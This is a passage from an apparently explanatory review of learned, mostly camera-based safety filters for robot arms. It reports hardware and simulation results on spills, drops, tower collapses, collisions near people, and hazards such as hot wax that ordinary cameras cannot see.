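In the hardware trials in *When World Models Lie*, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. The trials compared four filters, including the candy-bag method retrained on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. Each filter ran under three conditions on replays of 20 recorded throws that would succeed and 20 that would miss, for 480 runs in total.

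When the throws resembled the training data, all four filters rescued many of the bad ones. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the candy-bag method rescued hardly any. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar transitions as failures, still rescued many, and so did the filter that tracks its world model's recent prediction errors.

In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second at 15 Hz. UNISafe detected little wrong, probably because the old images were still familiar. The best of the three comparison filters rescued half as many throws as the error-tracking filter.

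So a change in motion can make the candy-bag method fail even when the object and the scene stay the same. The jerk was an unfamiliar action on a familiar object, which makes this failure somewhat different from the M&M's problem, where a familiar action was replayed on an unfamiliar object.

Seo and Bajcsy varied the object's physics directly. In a simulated task, an arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third, and the simulator changes the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness from trial to trial. The cameras can't see any of these. They ran 2,000 trials for each base policy:

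| Base policy | Physics | Failures, no filter | Failures, plain latent filter | Failures, Seo and Bajcsy's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained by reinforcement learning | varied | 54% | 54% | 19% |
| trained by reinforcement learning | fixed | 56% | 39% | 18% |
| diffusion policy | varied | 42% | 40% | 24% |
| diffusion policy | fixed | 51% | 35% | 25% |

The plain filter helped when the physics stayed fixed but was nearly useless when it varied, even though its world model had trained on blocks with varied physics, including slippery and sticky ones. The filter rates each action by the average of its predicted outcomes, so an action looks safe if the block usually stays in place. Seo and Bajcsy's filter instead searches for the worst outcome that is still plausible under the world model and rates the action by that.

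They tested the same idea on a real arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They left the spatula bare or covered it with one of two kinds of tape to change the friction, and replayed the same motions on all three surfaces. Their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. This suggests that the candy bag problem could be handled without recordings of every product, as long as the training data include enough variety for the model to represent differences between bags. A filter trained on one kind of bag would not include other kinds, such as stiff ones, among its plausible outcomes.

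### Keeping the candy in and still lifting the bag

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested LatentCBF, the barrier filter with a graded margin, on the Skittles bag again, this time counting stalls. They used a newer version of the image encoder, DINOv3, and trained the world model on 735 recordings of random motions, exploration by a human operator and runs of the diffusion policy that the filter would later guard.

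In the first test, the arm replayed a diagonal lift, upwards and sideways, instead of running a policy. The gripper already held the closed end of the bag. Without a filter, the bag rose and spilled every time. A switching filter kept the bag down but also allowed very little sideways movement. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the bag slide along the table.

This test also included a version of LatentCBF whose critic trained only on the fallback policy's actions, not on the mixed data. It moved erratically and spilled in 20% of runs. The team plotted ten runs per method, so 20% may mean as few as two spills.

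In the main experiment, the filters guarded a diffusion policy. The policy had learned both unsafe grasps at the bag's closed end and safe grasps at its open end from 215 demonstrations. The team chose three starting positions of the gripper and bag. The policy always took the unsafe grasp from the first and the safe grasp from the second, while its behaviour varied from the third. Each method ran 20 times from each position.

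Each cell gives the percentages of failures, stalls and safe successes, in that order.

| Filter | Unsafe start | Safe start | Mixed start | All 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
| switching, graded margin | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| barrier, yes/no margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 85 / 15 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
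| barrier, graded margin (LatentCBF) | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

None of the filters let a candy bag spill in this experiment, so they differed only in how often the robot stalled. The policy spilled in 37 of 60 trials without a filter and stalled in 37 of 60 with the switching filter. In both cases it succeeded safely in 23 trials (38%). The switching filter therefore made the robot safer but no more useful. The previous year's candy-bag study could not have shown this because it didn't count stalls.

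The barrier filter with a yes/no margin did no better, since its safety value gives no early warning. A graded margin was not enough by itself either, because the switching filter used the same graded safety value as LatentCBF and still failed. Only LatentCBF, which combines a barrier filter with a graded margin, worked. From the unsafe start, the robot spilled in all 20 trials without LatentCBF and lifted safely in all 20 with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

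How far this result carries over depends on the policy, because LatentCBF cannot pick up a bag itself. It blocks the dangerous part of the motion, and the diffusion policy plans again from new images until it takes the safe grasp it learned from its demonstrations. A policy that had learned only the closed-end grasp, like the weak policy in the earlier study, would have no safe grasp to switch to. With LatentCBF filtering its actions, it would probably slide the bag around the table until time ran out.

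LatentCBF stalled in 60% of trials from the mixed start. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushes the arm into positions absent from the diffusion policy's demonstrations, and the policy then fails to finish the task. The system succeeded safely in 8 of 20 trials (40%) with the filter and 3 of 20 (15%) without it, but two equally good systems would differ by at least this much in about one comparison in six. The filter also reduced spills from 17 to none, which is a much clearer difference.

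The overall figure of 80% also depends on the starting positions. At one of the three, the policy needs no help, and every method scored 100%. Across the other two, safe success was 8% without a filter, 8% with the switching filter and 70% with LatentCBF. More trials from the mixed start would have lowered the average, and more from the unsafe start would have raised it. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the arm would succeed in someone's kitchen.

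The switching filter let 4 of 15 trials spill in one study and none of 60 in the other, but this does not show that filters improved, because almost everything else changed between the studies: the encoder, the recordings, the margin, the critic's training data, the base policy and the starting positions. The later filter had also trained on the behaviour of the policy it guarded. The team did not repeat the tests with other candy, so it is unknown whether LatentCBF works with a stiff bag.

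### Liquids

Very few hardware trials, if any, have tested a learned, camera-based filter on a liquid that can spill. None of the latent-filter studies described so far includes one. The closest is the rice-pouring experiment by Kim and colleagues, but rice neither sloshes nor keeps a level surface. The real-robot systems that handle liquids each cover only part of the problem.

The emergency stop by Hynninen and Kyrki is the closest to a safety filter because it overrides another controller, but it doesn't learn or use a camera to steer. It models the liquid as a pendulum, plans two seconds ahead and revises the plan 20 times a second.

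Hynninen and Kyrki tested the effect of errors in that model by giving the controller a pendulum that was 50% too long. With 10 cm of water in the cup, the slosh reached 7.7°, against a limit of 5°. With a pendulum 50% too short, the arm braked more gently than necessary and the slosh reached only 3.9°. An overshoot of 2.7° would spill a cup filled to the limit, but the 4 cm cup with 1 cm of free height tolerates 14°. A modest error in the cup's shape is therefore acceptable if the controller leaves some room.

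The stop controller assumes that the liquid's surface is level with the cup when braking begins. A planner designed to avoid sloshing ensures this, but a learned policy such as a diffusion policy does not. In simulation, Hynninen and Kyrki started the stop with the surface already tilted by up to 5°. For tilts in one direction, the slosh stayed within 1° of the limit when the initial tilt was at most 3.3°, and exceeded it by 2.6° at 5°. For another direction, the excess grew in proportion to the initial tilt. A filter behind a diffusion policy would need a camera or a force sensor to estimate the liquid's motion while the arm is still moving.

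*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from a camera's colour and depth images, then asks a language model what would be unsafe for the object in the gripper. For a cup of water near a laptop, the resulting rules are to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, approach the laptop cautiously and not rotate the cup. A barrier filter enforces these rules. The team demonstrated the system on a real arm with a human operator and with diffusion policies in a kitchen.

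These rules cover where a spill would do damage and how far the cup may tilt, and they are the same for a full cup and a nearly empty one. The filter also has no model of sloshing, so an upright cup far from any laptop could still spill if the arm braked hard enough. However, the filter needs no recordings of spills, and it can apply the rules to a new laptop.

*GRITS* (2025) makes greater use of learning, for a robot that scoops food. A network predicts how much a planned motion would spill. As the diffusion policy refines its plan, the method shifts the plan slightly at each late step in the direction that lowers the predicted spillage. It makes no shifts earlier because the plan is still close to random noise. The team trained it on six foods and chose ten others, with different shapes and materials, for testing.

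This guidance happens inside the policy. No separate controller checks the finished motion or takes over if the policy still goes wrong. The foods were solids, from fine particles to large pieces. A spill predictor of this kind could serve as the margin in a safety filter, but the rest of the filter would still have to be built.

The candy results are a weak guide to what would happen with water, mainly because water moves faster. Water in the 4 cm cup swings 3.4 times per second, as worked out earlier, so a filter running at 15 Hz makes between four and five decisions per swing, and the candy-bag world model's three frames cover less than half a swing. Skittles in a bag give the filter more time because friction holds them in place until something dislodges them.

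## Hardware tests on falling, dropping and collision

Trials with rigid objects are easier to repeat than trials with candy or water. Chuang and colleagues ran a far larger hardware test than any of the spill studies, in which a robot hand attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. They wanted to keep the hand from dropping the object.

### Dropping objects from a robot hand

A robot arm held the four-fingered hand at a chosen angle. For each goal, the hand had ten seconds to move an object it was already holding to a new position and orientation. The lightbulb was real, and the knife, wineglass and rubber duck were 3D-printed copies. The team put grip tape only on the fingertips and left the rest of the hand as slippery plastic.

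Each run consisted of 50 consecutive goals. The team tested two base policies, one using motion capture and one using a depth camera, each with and without a filter. Each of these four combinations ran with all four objects at six wrist orientations, including palm up and palm down, for a total of 96 runs. For each object and orientation, all four combinations attempted the same goals in the same order.

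A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23°) of the target at any moment in the ten seconds. The object counted as dropped if it was more than 25 cm from the hand for 0.15 seconds. The simulations used a 30 cm threshold, but the real table was sometimes less than 30 cm from the hand. After a drop, the team put the object back in the hand and continued with the next goal.

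### A small correction to every action

The filter is an adaptation of ResSafe, a method developed for humanoid robots. It has no world model and does not compute a safety value. Instead, a network adds a correction δ to every action a of the base policy:

executed action = a + δ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

The action has 16 numbers, one per joint. The network learns its corrections by reinforcement learning in simulation, where each step before a drop earns the reward

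r = 1 / (1 + w · ‖δ‖² / 16)

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the 16 squared corrections, and w sets the size of the penalty for them. A step without a correction has a reward of 1. If w is 0.5 and the network changes every joint's action by 0.2, the reward is 0.98.

A drop ends the trial and all future rewards, which are worth up to about 100 at the team's discount factor of 0.99. One second of small corrections (20 steps) lowers the total reward by about 0.4, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an imminent drop by about half a percentage point. The network therefore learns to make many small corrections long before a drop is certain, whereas a switching filter does nothing until the safety value reaches a threshold.

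During training, the network received w as an input, with values between 0 and 2, so an operator can adjust the filter without retraining it. At w = 0 the filter is not penalized for correcting the base policy, and at w = 2 it stays close to that policy. The team chose 0.5 for the main hardware test after comparing settings in simulation.

The filter doesn't receive the goal as input, so it can't account for whether a correction moves the object away from the target. It also works only for the object and the base policy it was trained with. Training the filter takes about four hours, compared with 28 hours or more for the base policy.

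### What the filter saved and what it cost

Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals. A run lasted 500 seconds, and a run without a drop counts as 500 in the averages.

| Base policy | Filter | Goals reached | Drops | Average time to first drop | Goals reached before first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| motion capture | none | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s | 31.8 of 50 |
| motion capture | correction | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s | 42.9 of 50 |
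| depth camera | none | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s | 17.8 of 50 |
| depth camera | correction | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s | 26.0 of 50 |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the robot reached 44 fewer goals, nearly four for each drop prevented. With the camera, it prevented 42 drops and the robot reached 62 fewer goals, about one and a half for each drop prevented. Losing that many goals is worthwhile if the robot is carrying a real wineglass, but not if it is carrying a plastic duck.

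The share of goals reached understates the filter's benefit, because a drop in this experiment wasted at most the rest of a ten-second window. In a kitchen, a broken glass would end the task. The number of goals reached before the first drop better reflects that situation, and the filter raised it by 35% with motion capture and by 46% with the camera.

### Why the camera version matters more

The motion-capture policy relies on eight cameras around a cage and 10 to 12 small markers on each object, a setup few homes or laboratories would have. The camera version is the relevant one for vision-only safety because it uses a single stereo camera on the wrist and the robot's own readings. A neural network turns each pair of images into a map of distances, which goes to both the base policy and the filter. Motion capture still ran during the camera trials, but only to score them.

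This filter uses only vision in operation, but its first version learned in a simulator that supplied exact positions and contacts. A second network then learned to produce the same corrections from depth images. Training a filter for the candy bag this way would require a realistic simulator of the bag.

The results with motion capture show what the correction method can do when the robot knows almost exactly where the object is. The filtered camera policy still dropped objects almost three times as often as the unfiltered motion-capture policy. Most of those drops came from one object:

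| Object | Drops with the camera, no filter | Drops with the camera and filter | Drops with motion capture, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| lightbulb | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| rubber duck | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| knife | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| wineglass | 51 | 40 | 3 |

Excluding the wineglass, the filtered camera policy dropped 6 objects in 900 goals and the unfiltered motion-capture policy dropped 13. For the other three objects, a filter with one camera therefore made up for the loss of motion capture in terms of drops.

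To investigate the gap, the team compared the camera policy's estimate of the object's pose with the motion-capture data. The estimated orientation was off by more than 45° in 21% of the steps with the wineglass and 22% with the knife. For the duck and the lightbulb, the estimates were about as accurate as in simulation. Poor perception probably explains why the policy reached few goals with the knife and the wineglass. It doesn't fully explain the drops, because the filter prevented 18 of 22 drops with the knife even though the orientation errors were similar to those with the wineglass.

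### When the correction gets in the way

Chuang and colleagues also tested the camera policy in situations outside its training. In one test, the arm swung the hand through large angles for 30 seconds while the fingers kept an object turning. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. In three of the filtered trials with the lightbulb, however, the hand held the bulb but the fingers barely moved, effectively stalling.

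In other tests, the filter reduced task performance with no measurable benefit. When spinning a lightbulb about the bulb's axis, the hand never dropped it, with or without the filter. With the palm up, the filter reduced the average number of turns per goal from 1.24 to 0.74. The motion-capture policy also attempted goals farther from the palm than those in its training. It reached 28 to 42 of 50 goals per object without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. Only the wineglass fell, twice with the filter and twice without it.

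The filter did worst in complete tasks, even at w = 1.5, where its corrections are smaller. The robot picked up the duck and placed it upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. It screwed in the lightbulb in 4 of 5 trials without the filter and 3 of 5 with it. Neither the policy nor the filter was trained on picking things up, so these tasks test the filter on a job it wasn't trained for. Success on the wineglass task, in which the hand picks up the glass and flips it twice, fell only from 7 of 10 trials to 6 of 10.

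### Pulling a block out of a tower

A robot can drop an object when its grip fails, but an arm working on a stack can also cause objects it never touches to fall. Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe, their filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, on a real tower of wooden blocks. The arm had to pull out one block and place it on top without collapsing the tower.

The world model was trained on 720 recordings from a wrist camera and a scene camera: 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random motions that did not touch the tower. A tower can collapse in many more ways than 90 recordings can show, so this task suits a filter that is cautious about anything unfamiliar.

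In a demonstration with a person controlling the arm, UNISafe allowed the delicate movements needed to tilt a block and ease it out of a tower, but intervened when the commands became erratic. The plain latent filter, which does not measure uncertainty, let erratic commands through, and the tower fell.

For a quantitative test, the team took 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse and replayed their commands with each filter switched on:

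| Filter | Threshold for intervening | Collapses | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain latent filter | 0.2 | 82% | 8% |
| UNISafe | 0.05 | 8% | 19% |

The plain filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, so the team raised its threshold to make it intervene earlier. It still allowed about 41 of the 50 collapses, compared with about 4 for UNISafe. The different thresholds can't explain UNISafe's advantage, because they favoured the plain filter.

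The difference was much larger than in the simulated block task, where UNISafe reduced failures from 30% to 20%. One likely reason is that after the filter intervenes, a replay continues with commands that no longer fit the scene, while a policy tries again and may find another way to topple the stack.

The replay test also counts a standing tower as a good outcome even if the block is still inside it. All 50 recordings were unsafe, so the test cannot show how often UNISafe would interrupt a careful pull. Only the demonstration with the human operator addresses that, and it does not include a count of interruptions.

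The team also kept the arrangement of the blocks fixed, apart from small variations. They acknowledge that the filter can't reliably protect a tower with a different layout. But it can detect that such a tower is unfamiliar.

### Giving the forbidden outcome as an image

UNISafe's definition of a collapse is fixed during training, but in some tasks the forbidden outcome changes. For example, a robot that sweeps clutter off a table may have to keep it out of one area in the morning and collect it there in the afternoon. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, trained a filter that takes an image of the forbidden outcome as an input, and tested it on a real arm with this sweeping task.

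The filter's margin measures how much the current scene resembles the forbidden image:

margin = −similarity(current scene, forbidden image)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that describe the images. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. With a threshold of −0.7, for example, any scene with a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a failure.

The world model's own descriptions were a poor basis for this comparison, because two images can look alike when the arm is in the same place even if the clutter is not. The team therefore trained another network to convert the descriptions so that their similarity reflects the features that matter for failure.

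To train the filter, the team picked random images from the world model's recordings and treated each as a forbidden outcome. The critic and the fallback policy received the image along with the current state and learned to avoid what it showed. At run time, a user can supply an image of a new outcome to avoid without retraining the filter. This removes part of the labelling problem described earlier.

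The similarity threshold comes from conformal calibration on pairs of images that the user has labelled as similar. The user chooses the minimum share of these pairs that must be classified as similar. Raising this share from 90% to 95% lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps further away from the forbidden outcome.

The guarantee covers the comparison of two images, but the filter applies the same threshold to its safety value, which also depends on how well the critic has learned. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the critic's errors are small.

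They report that one filter adapted to different images, performed about as well as a filter trained for a single constraint, and handled constraints that the specialised filters could not represent. A single image is a natural way to mark an area of a table, but it is less suitable for a spill or a collapse, because two spills or two collapses can look very different.

### Predicting the outcome before moving

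Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, built a filter into a *world-action model*, a network that predicts video of a task and generates the robot's actions. Such a model already contains a way to predict what an action will do, so the filter doesn't need a separate world model. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes a short sequence of 16 commands.
2. The video part of the network predicts a low-resolution image of the scene after those commands.
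3. A small network called Safe-Guard takes the current images, the predicted ones, the robot's state and the commands. It gives a risk between 0 and 1 for each command and for the whole sequence, and the highest of these counts.
4. If the risk is below a threshold, the real arm carries out the first eight commands and the policy plans again. Otherwise the arm retreats in small steps before the policy makes a new proposal.

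Safe-Guard resembles the shield for pouring rice, but uses a learned retreat decision instead of a classifier for spilled grains. It shares the shield's main weakness of checking only the next second or so. It scores the policy's proposals but not the retreat.

The team created the training data by deliberately disturbing demonstrations. Their software pushed the gripper too low, for example, or opened it slightly while it carried an object, then recorded whether anything collided, slipped or fell. This produced 25,434 short examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. Almost all came from simulation, and the team used 258 human-checked examples to adapt Safe-Guard to the real arm.

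The hardware safety test used three staged hazardous situations with 20 layouts each, and every method ran on the same layouts. Two observers counted hazards from video without knowing which method was running.

| Check before each motion | Runs with a hazard, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| none | 43 |
| collision check with a depth camera | 19 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 13 |
| monitor with a separate world model | 11 |
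| Safe-Guard | 6 |

Shan and colleagues show Safe-Guard preventing toppling, among other hazards, on this arm. The 43 and 6 are totals over all three situations, not rates for toppling alone.

Safe-Guard raised three false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. In five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with the check and 151 without it, so the check interfered little when there was no staged danger. The results of the staged runs are hazard counts, which do not show how often the robot retreated and then completed the task safely.

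The simulated trials show more clearly which failures the predicted images help to prevent. In 400 trials, a check that used exact geometry reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11. It reduced object falls and slips only from 56 to 49, whereas Safe-Guard reduced them to 25. The predicted images also improved detection of falls and slips about three times as much as detection of contacts. Slips can be detected only from what happens to the object, while collisions can often be predicted from the arm's path.

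Rejecting proposals at random, as often as Safe-Guard did, barely reduced hazards, so the benefit came from which motions Safe-Guard rejected. Hazardous trials fell from 27.0% to 10.8% in familiar tasks, and by less, from 29.8% to 17.3%, in four tasks that Safe-Guard had not trained on.

### How avoiding a collision can ruin the task

Collisions are easy to define, but a filter's evasive movement may leave the base policy unable to continue. LatentCBF, the barrier filter for the candy bag, sometimes caused stalls by pushing the arm into positions absent from the diffusion policy's demonstrations. Moving the arm sideways to avoid a person's hand can also put it in unfamiliar positions, making the policy's next plan unreliable even after the danger has passed.

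UNISafe also increased stalls in the simulated block task. With a diffusion policy, they rose from 4% to 28%, a much larger increase than with the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) propose *path-consistent* filtering, which changes the arm's speed but not its path. Their filter, PACS, converts the policy's planned motions into a smooth path through the same points. It checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm could move a little further and then brake to a stop on that path.

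For this check, PACS computes every place that the arm and the person could occupy before the arm has stopped. If a hand can move at 1.5 m/s and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand could travel 30 cm in that time. The arm must therefore start braking while the hand is at least 30 cm from the rest of the arm's path. If the check passes, the arm moves on. Otherwise, it carries out the braking motion that passed the previous check, so a verified stop is always available.

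The safety proof depends on measuring the positions of people and objects with a known maximum error, and on a limit to how fast they can move. The base policy uses cameras, but the filter needs these measurements, so the results are not evidence for camera-only safety.

Slowing the arm could give a policy inputs unlike those in its training data, so the team gave the policy only images and joint angles, without speeds. A paused arm then produces almost the same input as one moving quickly through the same position.

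### Hardware results with people nearby

PACS was tested on a Franka arm in three tasks, with 30 runs per condition. In the first, the arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table, and no contact was allowed. In the second, it took a block from a moving hand, and in the third, it brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face. The last two tasks allowed contact below an energy limit.

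| Task | Base policy | Task finished, no filter | Task finished, PACS | Safe success, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorting | diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| taking a block from a hand | diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| feeding | diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 63% |

PACS prevented every violation and barely changed how often the robot finished its task. A violation occurs whenever the arm and the person could collide with too much energy if the person made the worst possible movement, so a run can include a violation without any contact. The unfiltered arm was in such a state 56% of the time, and its safe success rate was 0% in all four cases.

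In the sorting task, the team also tried a barrier filter that steers the arm away from the person's hand. The robot finished 43% of the runs with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter pushed it into areas the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover from there. With PACS, the gripper stayed within the demonstrated area and slowed down when the hand was close.

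### Braking or steering

Braking works well when the obstacle, such as a person's hand, is likely to move away by itself. If it stays in the path, the arm stops in front of it and stalls. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning.

Steering can also help the base policy. LatentCBF's sideways corrections gave the diffusion policy a chance to find its safe grasp, whereas braking along the planned path would have left the gripper holding the wrong end of the bag. KNOWS, which also steers, did not lower average task success in simulation. Its base policy, π0.5, was trained on much more varied data than the 50 demonstrations per task in the PACS experiments, and this may have helped it recover after being steered off its path.

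The choice also depends on whether stopping is safe. An arm can usually pause safely beside a person, but stopping won't save a glass that is slipping from the hand or a block that has begun to fall, and an abrupt stop can spill a full cup. In these cases the robot has to correct its motion, and do so early enough that the correction can be small.

WAtcher's retreat is a compromise between the two. In simulation, the arm moves back towards the start of the last motion that passed the check, so it returns to a position where the policy was recently working. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) addresses a similar concern in driving with a filter that keeps the planned steering angle and changes only the car's acceleration, because a sideways correction could push the car towards another lane.

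A camera-only version of PACS would need a reliable limit on the error of its position estimates. The in-hand policy's large errors in the knife's orientation show that this may be hard to achieve. If a filter had to allow for errors of that size at every moment, the arm would spend much of its time braking unnecessarily.

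## Hardware tests on hazards the camera cannot see

In most of the hardware trials so far, a camera could see the danger in advance, such as a bag held by the wrong end, a leaning block or a hand near the arm. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) first reported the wax experiment mentioned earlier, in which colour images do not show the danger. A later version of the study added the opaque bottle of rice.

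The wax test has an *estimation gap*. Images don't show whether the wax is overheating now, so a filter can't learn a reliable margin from them. The bottle test has a *prediction gap*. Images show a spill only once it has happened, so the world model can forecast the wrong future even when the margin is accurate.

### Wax on a hotplate

The base policy gripped a pan of wax and held it still over a hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan. The team trained three world models on recordings of a person moving the pan up and down, built a switching filter from each, and ran each filter 20 times.

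| Input while running | Images the model learned to predict | Pan lifted | When the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 3 of 20 | at about 69 °C on average, with a wide spread |
| colour and thermal | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | at about 71 °C, just below the limit |
| colour | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | earlier than with the thermal camera, and at more variable temperatures |

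The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With so few trials, its true lift rate could be from 4% to 39%, and the true rate of the other two could be as low as 80%. Even so, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The lift rate measures only whether the rescue happened. A program that lifted the pan immediately would also score 20 of 20, without warming the wax. The team also ended a trial when the filter's own classifier detected a failure, so the 85% is the share of trials without a rescue, not the share in which the wax was measured to overheat.

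The colour-only filter intervened at a lower average temperature than the filter with the thermal camera, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the heat. To find out why, Kim and colleagues gave each world model five steps of a held-out recording and had it predict the next 16 steps, about five seconds. Both models missed about a fifth of the failures, but the colour-only model also predicted failure for 16% of the safe outcomes, compared with 0.4% for the model with the thermal camera. In one example, the colour-only model correctly predicted images of the pan rising but wrongly classified them as a failure.

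A fallback policy trained on those predictions learned that lifting was dangerous, so the false alarm ruled out the only rescue, even though engineers usually treat false alarms as the cautious kind of error.

### A filter that avoids seeing the failure

A simulated car shows the same problem in a simpler form. The car heats up inside a round hot area and cools down outside it. The team drew the colour images so that a burn becomes visible only after the car leaves the area. They placed a cool, stationary car inside the hot area. With thermal images, the fallback policy drove it out before it burned, but with colour images alone, the car stayed where it was.

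The safety recursion explains this choice. No colour image taken inside the hot area shows a burn, so the margin there is always 1, and staying has a value of 1. Leaving produces an image of either a burnt car, with a value of −1, or an undamaged one, with a value of 1. If the world model assigns equal probability to these outcomes, the average value of leaving is 0. Staying therefore has the higher value, even though the car burns.

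### How to intervene and when

The third wax filter had a colour camera but no thermal camera on the robot. Its world model was trained to predict both colour and thermal images. The thermal recordings showed that a lifted pan stops overheating. This is true of every pan, so the model could learn it in training and apply it later without a thermal camera. That was enough for the fallback policy to learn *how* to intervene.

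The right time to intervene depends on the temperature of the wax in this particular pan, which the colour image still doesn't show, so the filter acted early and inconsistently. This is acceptable if the only aim is to prevent overheating, but a cook who needs the wax at 70 °C would often get it too cold.

Training a filter with an extra sensor and then removing the sensor works best when the same rescue is right whatever the hidden quantity is. For example, lifting is right whether the wax is cool or hot. If the right response were to add water to a dry pan but never to a full one, the filter could not select a rescue without information about how much water was in the pan.

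### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice test, the rescue was simply to stop the arm, so the only difficulty was knowing when to do it. A diffusion policy tipped an opaque bottle that was either full or empty. The team compared two shields of the kind described earlier, one using only a colour camera and the other also using a GelSight sensor. This sensor is a soft fingertip pad with a small camera inside that records how the pad deforms under load, so a heavy bottle gives a different image from a light one.

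Before calibration, the colour-only world model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the motions that caused one. The team then set each shield's threshold so that it should accept at most 12% of motions that cause a spill.

| Shield | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| colour camera | about 14% | 18% |
| colour camera and touch | about 14% | 60% |

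Calibration made the shields about equally safe, but not equally useful. The colour-only shield allowed nearly the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty, as expected if its images carry almost no information about the contents. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because loosening it until the shield allowed 60% of the empty pours would probably have let through about 60% of the full ones too. The shield with the touch sensor could distinguish full bottles from empty ones, but it still blocked 40% of harmless pours.

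### Measuring the gap before deployment

The 0-to-1 scores given earlier for colour and thermal images can serve as a diagnostic. To compute one, Kim and colleagues freeze the world model's image encoder and train a small *linear probe* on its output, a classifier that gives the probability that a frame is unsafe. The score is

score = 1 − (average penalty of the probe) / (entropy of the labels)

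The penalty for a frame is −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. The entropy is the average penalty when the predicted probability of "unsafe" is always the overall share of unsafe frames. A score of 0 therefore means that the images don't improve on this constant prediction, and 1 means that they determine the label. The score is based on *mutual information*.

Suppose 10% of frames are unsafe. A probe that gives every image a 10% probability of being unsafe has an average penalty of 0.325, which equals the entropy, so it scores 0. Its accuracy is 90% because it classifies every frame as safe.

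The wax results show the same effect. Accuracy was 87% for colour images and 97% for thermal ones, but their scores were 0.221 and 0.801. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, so an unsafe frame rated 45% unsafe counts the same as one rated 1%. The penalties for these errors are 0.8 and 4.6, respectively.

The F1 score is as misleading here as in the car test. After five steps of history, the colour-only wax model scored 0.92, less than the 0.95 a classifier would get by labelling everything safe.

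The diagnostic gives only a lower bound, since a stronger probe might extract more from the same images. It also covers only the present moment, so the rice bottle's score of 0.96 did not reveal the prediction gap. A low score doesn't mean a filter will fail completely. The third wax filter's encoder scored only 0.15, and the filter's timing was correspondingly poor, but it lifted the pan every time.

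Someone preparing a robot for a new task could run the checks as follows:

1. Record the task with a reference sensor that measures the hazard directly, such as a thermal camera or a scale. Include failures and near misses. The reference sensor can stay in the laboratory afterwards.
2. Divide the recordings into three groups, keeping each recording whole, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Train the probe on the first group, adjust its probabilities on the second and compute the score on the third. Kim and colleagues divided 40 wax recordings into 32, 4 and 4. Four test recordings are very few, so it would be wise to repeat this with other divisions.
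3. Repeat the test for each sensor that the robot could carry. The team gives no pass mark, so the comparison between sensors matters more than any single score.
4. Test the forecasts too. Start the world model from a few recorded steps, have it predict the results of the recorded actions, and count missed failures and false alarms separately.

A low score alone doesn't show whether the camera missed the hazard or the encoder discarded it, but matched scenes can help. In a simulated maze, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of one block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. Although the block was visible in the camera images, a filter that used the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, was right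 about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

The same test works on a real robot, by comparing photographs of a full bottle and an empty one in the same pose. A better encoder can help only if the photographs differ.

### Adding heat, force, touch or sound

A thermal camera is the most direct way to detect heat that an ordinary camera cannot see. The robot in *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) uses one to choose between two identical bottles, one holding water at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C. The system converts the thermal image into a colour picture, so an image network trained on ordinary photographs can process it without retraining. A safety filter also keeps the arm away from a hot object that was absent from the training demonstrations.

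Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, added force data to a monitor that predicts problems. They recorded 2,852 runs of 18 tasks, such as inserting plugs and wiping surfaces, and marked the frames in which something went wrong, for example when a plug jammed or a wiper lost contact. Their world model predicts the video and the forces at the wrist for the next 50 steps, about 1.7 seconds.

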